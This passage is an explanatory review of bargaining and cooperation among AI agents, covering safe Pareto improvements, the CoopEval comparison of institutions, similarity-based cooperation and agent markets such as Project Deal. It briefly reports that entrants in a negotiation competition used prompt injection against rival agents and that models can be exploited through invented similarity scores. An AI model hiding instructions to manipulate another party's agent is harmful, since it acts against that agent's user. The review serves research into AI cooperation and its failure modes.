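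But flexible agents can be exploited, because they end up following the equality norm whenever their partner accepts nothing else. A developer who expects to meet flexible agents can therefore gain by building a rigid one. If both developers do this, their agents are back at 0.12.

Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on what agents can achieve if neither is exploitable. Suppose A's agent follows its part of an equilibrium that yields (8, 4), while B's agent follows its part of one that yields (4.8, 4.8). A cannot get more than 4.8 against B's agent, or A would have had a reason to depart from the second equilibrium. Likewise, B cannot get more than 4 against A's agent. Together they get at most (4.8, 4), and they can do far worse if each treats the other's norm as a breach and punishes it indefinitely.

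These agents were small neural networks, each trained for a single game, and they knew each other's rewards. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they may share more ideas about fairness. The balanced contracts in Wyse and colleagues' experiment look like a focal point, but each model was bargaining with a copy of itself. The experiment doesn't show what happens when developers give their agents different instructions about what is fair.

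### Improving the outcome without choosing it

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) instead have the parties make the possible failures less harmful, then leave the choice to their representatives.

In one example, geologists find oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with an army or without one. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so by default both have one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

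Each country leaves the decision to a representative, and neither can predict what the representatives will do. If each country expects to get 2, both will reject a coin flip for the desert, since it is worth only 1 on average. The countries can instead proceed as follows:

1. They tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and choose only whether to demand the desert or refrain.
2. They tell the representatives to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3, for example by tying their pay to that figure.
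3. The representatives now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices as they would have made with armies.
4. If both demand the desert, their unarmed leaders meet and no war follows. This outcome is worth 1 to each country.

| Representatives' choices | Default result, with armies | What the new instructions tell them | Actual result without armies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
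| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The new instructions leave neither country worse off, whatever the representatives would have chosen, and both gain if the result would have been war. The instructions are therefore a safe Pareto improvement. The countries do not need to agree on who should get the desert or how likely war was.

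The instructions must be conditional, because if Aliceland left its army at home unconditionally, Bobbesia could send its own and get 5, while Aliceland got −5. The argument also depends on two assumptions: the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

The second assumption is easy to doubt, because a representative who knows that a clash is now harmless may become bolder, unless they care only about the altered payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) notes that proving this to the other side requires a great deal of insight into how the representative makes decisions. Such proof may be possible for some software, but it seems out of reach for people who decide for themselves.

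A simulated conflict is another form of safe Pareto improvement. The two states in Fearon's example could fight over $100 at a cost of $20 each. They could bargain as before but replace any war with a lottery that has the same odds. If bargaining failed, each would then expect $50 instead of $30. But as with Powell's lottery for a throne, this works only if the loser accepts the result.

### Promises that others can check

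Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a version in which the parties decide for themselves and anyone can check afterwards whether they kept their promises. The parties first promise what they will really do for each combination of choices in a token game. They then play the game by writing their choices on slips of paper and revealing them together. The slips have no effect except to determine which promised actions the parties should take.

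*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers payments between players. It uses a version of Chicken in which B has a third option, to concede, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never concede by default, because swerving always gives B more. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, so the players can combine it with a payment from A to B.

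| What the slips say | Default payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A's slip says "dare" and B's says "swerve", B really concedes and A pays B 3, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. Every payoff in the token game is half the old payoff plus 2.5, so the players' incentives have the same structure as before, but no outcome is worse for either player than it was in the old game. If both slips say "dare", the players hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash. They can't remove the crash entirely, because daring would then be less risky and they might play differently.

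This method would not help Aliceland and Bobbesia. Three of their four default outcomes already have the highest possible total, so the token game must leave payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 unchanged. A rule that multiplies every payoff by the same number and then adds a constant would therefore have to leave −3 unchanged too.

An outsider can help in such cases. Suppose the countries can make payments and promise never to fight, whatever is on their slips. If both slips are marked "demand", each country pays out enough to end up at −3, as if they had fought. Peace is worth 2 to them in total and war −6, so these payments total 8. The countries sell the outsider, in advance, the right to this money.

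If both countries play the equilibrium that treats them alike, each demands the desert with probability 1/4, so both demand it with probability 1/16. The right is then worth 8/16 = 0.5 to a buyer with accurate beliefs. If the countries split that price, their average payoffs rise from 0.75 to 1 each, the most an equal division allows. The countries don't need to share a forecast. The buyer needs a forecast and must have no influence on the game, because the buyer would profit from a clash.

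Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested such methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments also made it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because payments let one player take more of the gain at the other's expense.

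The same reasoning can help whoever writes the rules. Suppose someone can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would play Chicken. But *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that it is sometimes possible to prove one game always has a better result than another without predicting how people will play either.

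### A floor under the losses

If the parties prefer different safe Pareto improvements, they have a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for players who have beliefs about each other and maximise their expected payoffs.

In one example, two people's AI assistants each insist on a different meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get 0.

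Suppose the assistants run programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. Each program has a default plan and a list of other outcomes it will accept, and the list can depend on the other program. If the default plans clash, the programs look for an outcome on both lists. If the lists share several outcomes, the programs also need a rule for choosing one. In principle, the choice of rule doesn't create a new conflict, because each assistant can adjust its program's list to allow for any rule.

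The first person can safely add slot 3 to their list, to use only when the programs would otherwise fail to agree. The second person gains nothing by refusing slot 1 and waiting for slot 3, because both slots are worth 1 to them. If slot 3 were worth 1.5 to them, they would gain by refusing slot 1. The second person can add slot 3 for the same reason, so the programs fall back on it instead of failing to schedule a meeting.

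DiGiovanni and colleagues generalise this with the Pareto meet minimum, the combination of payoffs in which each player gets their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is at least as well off in expectation using a program that will accept a fallback at this level. If both players use such programs, neither gets less than their payoff at the Pareto meet minimum.

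How much this floor helps depends on the game. It rules out results worse than complete surrender, which matters most when conflict destroys things that neither side would lose by giving in. In A and B's problem, the efficient outcomes range from (0, 6) to (10, 0), so each agent's lowest efficient payoff is 0. Each also gets 0 from disagreement, so the floor adds nothing.

More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe players who each expect the other to make a generous offer in the last round. Each concedes as little as possible while waiting, so they can end up barely above the floor.

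The proof assumes that each player is certain the other won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The argument for this is that punishing them would cost the other player the fallback. Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, has since raised several problems with the result:

- A player may respond only to whether the other is willing to renegotiate at all, and bargain harder against anyone who is.
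- One of the algorithms offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation, so it needs revision.
- The proof assumes that the players commit at the same time, but in practice one may move first to influence the other.
- Each player must be able to verify how the other's program would have behaved in different circumstances.

Expecting a safe Pareto improvement can also encourage an agent to take more risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an agent that demands 60 percent of a prize because it expects a safe Pareto improvement to soften any conflict. It would have demanded 50 percent if it had known that the other side would not take part. If the other side refuses, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. So a safe Pareto improvement is safe relative to the parties' original strategies, but those strategies may change once the parties expect it.

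### Would greater intelligence be enough?

A failed bargain wastes something both sides want, so we might expect sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid it. They would be better at finding deals, predicting each other and designing safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use such improvements without special encouragement. It still considers the issue worth working on, because earlier systems or the people in charge of them might first make commitments that rule these improvements out. Its informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

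Intelligent agents still face the problem of selection. In Nash's demand game, two players who each claim the full $100 have made no error in reasoning, because each claim is a best response to the other. Better prediction doesn't settle who should give in. If A can predict B's demand and B knows this, B gains by committing to a large demand that A will foresee and accept. If each can predict the other, both have this incentive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) describe equilibrium selection as unsolved and arguably unsolvable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that agents that can inspect each other's decision procedures may find aggressive commitments more attractive, because inspection makes those commitments more credible.

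The agents therefore need something in common beyond rationality, but they don't all have to favour the same norm. When Stastny and colleagues' adaptable agents played the game with outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 2), they failed to coordinate only if their lists of norms didn't overlap. Impartiality also rules out some demands. If the efficient outcomes are (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial standard favours the second, because it has a lower total, more inequality and a smaller payoff for the worse-off player.

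Agreement is easier before anyone knows which norm will favour them. Suppose A and B's payoffs are in dollars, and two developers must choose a norm before they learn whose agent will take which role. Each expects $6 under the Nash solution and $4.80 under the egalitarian one, so both should prefer the Nash solution unless they are very averse to risk. But a developer whose agents will nearly always act for sellers already knows their role, and has less reason to agree.

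## Which institutions work best for language-model agents under equal conditions?

Most experiments with AI agents test one institution at a time, and each experiment uses its own games, models and payoffs. Coded contracts helped the players in CT-Bench, for example, but we can't tell from that result whether a mediator would have helped them more. Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to compare institutions directly. They kept the games and models the same and changed only the institution.

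### Four institutions, the same games

CoopEval has six players: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash twice, with and without extended reasoning. It instructs each model to maximise its own points and does not give it the names of the games, though Gemini identifies the prisoner's dilemma in one published transcript.

The models played four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the running game.
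- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both get that amount. Otherwise the lower claimant gets the lower claim plus 2, and the other gets the lower claim minus 2. Both would like to end up at 5 each, but undercutting the other by one point always pays until both claim 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. But the second player earns more by keeping the money, so the first does better not to invest, and they get 4 each.
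- The public goods game is the three-player game from the discussion of mediators, in which each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

The models also played the stag hunt, a coordination game in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium but a player who cooperates alone does badly. They played every possible match-up three times under each institution except reputation, where partners changed at random. In total, they made more than 50,000 decisions.

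Under repetition, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players got new partners every round. One version showed them a partner's recent games, and a fuller version also showed the recent games of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and all the models voted on the proposals. A contract attached a payment to each action and took effect only if every player accepted it.

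### Equal in theory

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four institutions can, in theory, produce the payoffs of any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Under contracts or mediation, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields those payoffs. Repetition and full reputation records also have such an equilibrium, provided the continuation probability is high enough.

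The proof uses a version of grim trigger for each institution, with the original equilibrium as the punishment. With a contract, each player who cooperates collects a large payment from each of the others, so cooperating is the best choice whatever the others do, and the payments cancel out when everyone cooperates. A mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates. Reputation relies on the earlier rule that a player who punishes a cheat keeps their good standing. Players need the full records to apply this rule, because a partner's own history doesn't show whether the people they defected against deserved it.

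Agents in the experiments saw only three rounds of history, which weakens the guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 and then loses 1 in each of at least the next three rounds. At a continuation probability of 0.8, the expected loss over those three rounds totals 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95. This exceeds the gain, so cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium. But with short records, the proof no longer establishes that the players would want to carry out the punishment.

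Universal defection remains an equilibrium under contracts and reputation, as it does under mediation and repetition. If B will reject every contract, A gains nothing by signing one. A good record brings no benefit if everyone defects regardless. Some other forms of contract rule out inefficient equilibria, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that such contracts can divide the gains very unequally.

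### The scores

To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues put the results on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The table shows the average payoffs in each game on this scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No institution | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
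| Reputation, full records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 |

Contracts have the highest average, but almost all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediation 0.77, and repetition beats both in the trust game. Mediation probably suffers in the public goods game because a good mediator needs all three players to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't. The models were also better at writing contracts for this game. About 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did.

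The order roughly reverses in the stag hunt, where full cooperation is worth 5 points. The models averaged 3.67 without an institution, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 and 4.96 with the two kinds of reputation. Contracts did little to help GPT-4o and Qwen, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. Players in a stag hunt only need reassurance that the other player will cooperate, and a good record can provide that reassurance without changing any payoffs.

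Contracts move points between players, so a single model can score above 1, as Gemini without extended reasoning did with an average of 1.138. The total is no higher than under full cooperation, so another player must get less. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points and Claude only 0.85, less than Claude would have got if everyone had defected. Claude's average is very uncertain (±0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An institution can therefore have a high average score even when some of the agents who use it suffer large losses.

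### When better-earning models spread

These averages give every model equal weight, but people would probably stop using an agent that earned less than its rivals. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. All the models start with equal shares of a population. At each step, models that earn more against the current population gain share from those that earn less. After 1,000 steps, the average scores were:

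| | Equal shares | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No institution | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without an institution, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperates, and everyone ends up slightly poorer. With an institution, selection favours models that know how to use it. As the others disappear, the remaining models meet partners who cooperate reliably. (Reputation is missing because partners changed every round, so there was no table of payoffs for each match-up to run the simulation on.)

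The differences between the three institutions almost vanish after selection. Repetition needs neither a trusted mediator nor anyone to enforce payments, so a platform that expects only capable agents that meet often may gain little from the more demanding institutions. But the simulation only changes the shares of the original six players, so it can't show what happens when someone builds a new agent to exploit the cooperative ones.

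### Why did reputation do so badly?

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that the institutions differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what has changed and use that to make a good decision. A contract spells out the new payoffs. With a mediator, the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, the agent has to read a history, predict what its partner will do and choose a response.

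Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Models did worse with the fuller records, although the theorem requires them. Under reputation, 58 percent of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other institution. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, which removes much of the reason to earn a good record.

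But nobody has measured legibility separately from the scores it is supposed to explain, and some failures occurred in the first round, before there was any history to misread. In that round under reputation, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected at least half the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma.

Another possible explanation is that long histories overload the models. Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the records in the prisoner's dilemma. With full records, average payoffs were 1.54 when players could see two rounds, 1.36 with three and 1.41 with four. These results are at most weak evidence of overload. They also found that cooperation under reputation tended to be higher when the continuation probability was lower, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

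*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer histories. In the experiments, copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and could see between zero and 80 past rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 92 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but only 21 percent when it could see 80.

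The models cooperated much more when Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long record of cooperation, so the length of the text was not the main cause of the lower cooperation. A single defection stays visible in a long history and can provoke retaliation many rounds later, much as one mistake ends cooperation under grim trigger. They also trained a small model on examples of reasoning about future rounds, and its cooperation rate when given 80 rounds of history rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game.

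These results don't explain CoopEval's scores very well, since cooperation in Liu and colleagues' experiments was usually highest with histories of five rounds or fewer, and CoopEval showed three. They are more worrying for real agents, which may keep records of thousands of transactions.

The voting stage is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Under mediation and contracts, the models could propose rules and choose one together before they played. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. Under reputation, the models got raw histories and had no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour. Tewolde acknowledges that this may have disadvantaged reputation. A fairer comparison would let the models vote on a rule for judging each other's records, which would give them something like Hadfield and Weingast's classification institution.

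### Does better reasoning make agents less cooperative?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models were more likely to free-ride in a repeated public goods game. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found a similar pattern in games played once. The table shows how often pairs of related models cooperated in 100 trials of a prisoner's dilemma.

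| | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 |

Related models can differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of one-shot public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it worked through 15 steps first. In repeated games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned about five times as much as groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them.

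Tewolde and colleagues' results suggest that this contrast has faded because newer models defect with or without extended reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash defected in nearly all one-shot dilemmas in both modes, and so did the small Qwen model, which doesn't use extended reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train most models on transcripts of reasoning, including those that answer directly.

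Defecting was also the correct choice for the models, because their instructions told them to maximise their own points and defecting does that in this game. When Tewolde and colleagues added an institution, the models still most often explained their decisions by self-interest, but self-interest now favoured cooperation. Better reasoning about incentives therefore seems to hurt cooperation when the incentives favour defection, and may help once an institution has changed them.

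### Cooperating with similar agents

AI agents may have another reason to cooperate that people rarely have. If two agents, A and B, run on the same model, they will probably make the same choice, so A might expect B to cooperate if A does. This is a reason to cooperate under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it indicates about the world, but not under causal decision theory, because A's choice doesn't cause B's.

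*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) models this with *b*, the probability that if one player changes plan, the other makes the same change. If both players in the running game plan to cooperate, A expects 3 − 2*b* from switching to defection (1 with probability *b*, 3 otherwise), compared with 2 from cooperating. If both plan to defect, A expects 2*b* from switching to cooperation, compared with 1 from defecting. When *b* is above 1/2, cooperating is better for A in both cases and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind. Similarity therefore removes the mutual-defection equilibrium that survives under CoopEval's four institutions, but only for agents that accept the evidential reasoning.

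Many models apparently cooperate when given a high similarity score. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score between 0 and 100 percent before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, with most of the change at around 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never at the highest scores. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, which reproduces CoopEval's baseline result with several newer models.

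The models were much less careful about where the score came from. They responded about the same way whether it supposedly measured agreement on moral dilemmas, personality tests or science questions. Of the five models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored scores that compared random coin tosses or die rolls, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100 percent. Anyone who can invent a convincing score could therefore get these models to cooperate and then exploit them.

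Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing tests. Scores based on moral reasoning or personality tests produced about 72 percent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma. Kundu and colleagues rank this second among the institutions, just above mediation, but they compare this single-game result with CoopEval's average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition, mediation and contracts all did better. Scores based on difficult exam questions produced almost no cooperation, because the models' answers differed too much.

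Models that judged each other's similarity by reading answers and explanations gave high scores even on those exam questions. The resulting gains ranged from 40 to 80 percent, depending on the test and what the models could read. Similarity was also much less effective in games with more than two players.

### How far the ranking carries

CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each institution, in games with a few possible actions and perfect enforcement. Newer models have since replaced the ones it used. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) is the closest check with more recent models. It studied contracts with five models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4.

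In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, players choose both whether to cooperate and how much effort to make, and a contract can't depend on effort because nobody can observe it. The table shows the efficiency of the results, with 100 as the best possible. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's total, and some had neither instruction.

| | Own payoff | Neither instruction | Group total |
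| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Unenforced agreement | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced contract | 39 | 87 | 100 |

Enforced contracts still helped self-interested agents, as in CoopEval, but left a gap of about 60 points. These agents cooperated 82 percent of the time, as the contract required, but held back effort that it didn't cover. Without hidden effort, the gap was only 16 points and not statistically significant. Agents told neither to pursue their own interests nor to care about the group did just as well with an unenforced agreement. CoopEval told every model to maximise its own points, so it may overstate how much enforcement matters for agents with ordinary instructions. Agents that care about the group do best here, but Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can exploit them.

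Contracts also lost their advantage in a more complicated setting. Huang and colleagues had agents fish from a shared lake in a simulation similar to GovSim. When the fish grew back at a fixed rate, groups with enforced contracts caught less than groups that only talked, while groups with unenforced agreements caught more. The enforced contracts often set limits far below what the lake could sustain, and the agents renegotiated in only 12 percent of the rounds in which their contract was clearly inefficient. In CT-Bench, by contrast, automatically enforced contracts did better than contracts written in ordinary language.

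Tewolde proposes recording such differences on "mechanism cards", modelled on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. A card would list an institution's requirements, its theoretical guarantees, the version tested, how well it performed and what went wrong. The card for CoopEval's contracts would include the requirement that every action can be observed. A company that hires an AI agent to write software may not meet this requirement, because it can check whether the program arrived but may not find out for months how carefully the agent tested it.

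## What happens when AI agents bargain for people in markets?

The models in CoopEval played for points and were given the number of points each outcome was worth. An agent that buys a used bicycle for someone has a harder job because it has to learn what that person wants, find a seller, agree on a price and make sure the bicycle arrives. People already pay estate agents, brokers and recruiters for this kind of work, and some economists expect AI agents to do it for almost nothing.

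### Cheaper bargaining

The Coase theorem assumes that bargaining is free, but it usually takes people's time. Suppose a lamp is worth $30 to a buyer and $20 to its owner, so a sale would create $10 of value. If each of them has to spend half an hour on the sale and values that half hour at $8, the sale would take $16 worth of their time, so they don't trade. If two AI agents can arrange the sale for 10 cents each, the buyer and the owner gain $9.80 between them.

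Before the two people had agents, leaving the lamp unsold was efficient given the transaction costs, so neither made a mistake. Lowering those costs moves the frontier outward.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could bargain for people across much of the economy. People now do most of the work of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies, and agents may be able to do all of it cheaply. They expect agents to catch on first where people already use intermediaries, such as in housing and job search. A family that sells a house once a decade deals with professionals who do it every day, and an AI agent could draw on millions of past sales to help the family. At first, agents would take over single steps. Later, firms would redesign the whole process around agents that deal directly with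 each other.

Agents could also make better institutions practical. Some procedures economists have designed require people to put a value on every possible outcome. Few people would have the patience to do that when bargaining over a lamp, but an agent could do it for them.

Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether markets will become more efficient. Software has made it much easier to apply for jobs, for example, and many firms now report several times as many applications as in previous years. Easier bargaining has worsened a social dilemma in which each applicant gains by sending more applications, but if everyone does, employers have more to read and each application is less likely to succeed.

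An agent also has to know what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues say it might not, either because users can't fully describe their preferences or because agents misunderstand what users tell them. Better models reduce misunderstandings, but they can't act on preferences the user never expressed. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes, while a buyer may care about light, parks, the number of rooms and much else, some of which they discover only by looking at houses. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents sooner for tasks like selling, where preferences are easier to describe.

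### Bargaining with the neighbours

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, applies the same idea to externalities (effects of one person's actions on others who had no say in them). In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, residents' agents charge diesel trucks a fee to use their street, and a family whose child has asthma asks for more. When a detour would cost $5, a truck's agent pays a fee of $3 but takes the detour to avoid a fee of $8. Everyone's agents drop the fee when a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, whereas a ban on trucks would treat all these cases alike.

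Suing over a $3 fee would cost far more than $3, so Krier suggests automated escrow and reputation systems to make people pay. He also proposes a bargaining club to deal with holdouts, people who demand an absurd price because a project can't go ahead without them. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier argues that since every homeowner receives the same price, nobody gains by exaggerating.

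Paying every homeowner the same price can block a building that is worth more to the developer than it costs the neighbours. Suppose three homeowners would accept a new building for $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000, and the developer would gain $120,000 from it. Those amounts add up to only $90,000, but a common price that satisfies all three has to be at least $60,000 each, or $180,000 in total, so the developer walks away. The most reluctant homeowner also sets the price, and could raise it by exaggerating if the developer could pay more. If the club instead paid each homeowner the amount they entered, $90,000 would be enough, but then all three would have a reason to exaggerate.

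The obstacle here is private information, which faster communication between agents does not remove. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that it can prevent any procedure from guaranteeing every mutually beneficial trade, even with one buyer and one seller. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that, when everyone has to consent, the chance of an agreement can shrink towards zero as the group grows.

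Krier proposes two further safeguards. People who name a high price would pay a regular tax proportional to it, and a group that blocks a project would compensate those who lose from the decision. Both might discourage holdouts, but a homeowner who wants to block the building would never agree to either. Someone would have to impose them, and the bargain would then no longer be voluntary.

Krier acknowledges other limits. Someone has to decide at the start whether residents have a right to clean air or drivers have a right to pass, and this can affect the outcome as well as who pays. A poor farmer might accept a low price from a factory for the right to pollute, just because he needs the cash. Krier leaves decisions about rights to existing law and democratic politics, and he suggests that governments could pay for basic agents for people who can't afford them. Courts would still have to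 act against a trucking company that refused to pay. The state would also have to forbid some actions outright, such as releasing a pathogen, instead of leaving them to bargaining.

### Project Deal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested such a market with real belongings in *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office let AI agents trade for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

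Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees honored the deals from only one market, which was all-Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. The table compares the two models.

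| | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku |
| --- | --- |
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The median price was $12, so these differences are proportionally large. One seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer in an all-Opus market and in a mixed one, getting $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

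But the price affects only how the two people share the gain. If the bicycle was worth $20 to the seller and $80 to the buyer, their joint gain was $60 at either price. At $65, the seller gets $45 and the buyer $15. At $38, the seller gets $18 and the buyer $42. Both outcomes are on the frontier, so the stronger model only moved the outcome along it.

The additional deals may reflect a joint gain, because a trade that would not otherwise have happened can benefit both sides. But Anthropic counted the deals in markets where Opus and Haiku agents competed for the same goods, so an Opus agent may have bought something that another person would otherwise have got. The best evidence of a joint gain is indirect and comes from what participants said afterward. Most said they would take part again, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

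If the stronger model does not find better trades, the choice of model can become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the stronger model costs an extra $1 per deal and shifts the price by $2.50 in its user's favor. A person who upgrades alone gains $1.50, and the other person loses $2.50. If both upgrade, the shifts cancel out and each is $1 worse off than if neither had upgraded.

Participants with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which was which, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If the model made no difference to their preferences, a split at least this favourable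 to Opus would occur about 17 percent of the time. Any awareness of the disadvantage was therefore weak, but the survey was too small to rule it out.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews.

These participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made their agents, and they traded with colleagues. Anthropic points out that the market wasn't especially competitive. A business dealing with strangers' agents might try to manipulate them, for example by hiding instructions in a message to make an agent do something its user wouldn't want (prompt injection).

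### Agents that compete to win

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which agents had a reason to try prompt injection, and some entrants used it. People from many countries wrote prompts for agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times in several scenarios.

Vaccaro and colleagues measured how often agents reached deals and how much value those deals created, and separately measured how much of that value each agent claimed. Warm agents did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. Positive language, gratitude and questions were associated with more deals. Conversation and disclosure similarly helped people in the bargaining experiments described earlier.

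Instructions mattered in this competition, although they made little difference in Project Deal. The entrants were trying to win and could refine their prompts, whereas Anthropic's employees briefly described what they wanted in an interview.

An agent that negotiates well also has to find the right partner. In simulations where assistant agents shop on consumers' behalf and other agents represent businesses, frontier models can come close to the highest possible total benefit, but only under ideal search conditions.

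### Project Swap

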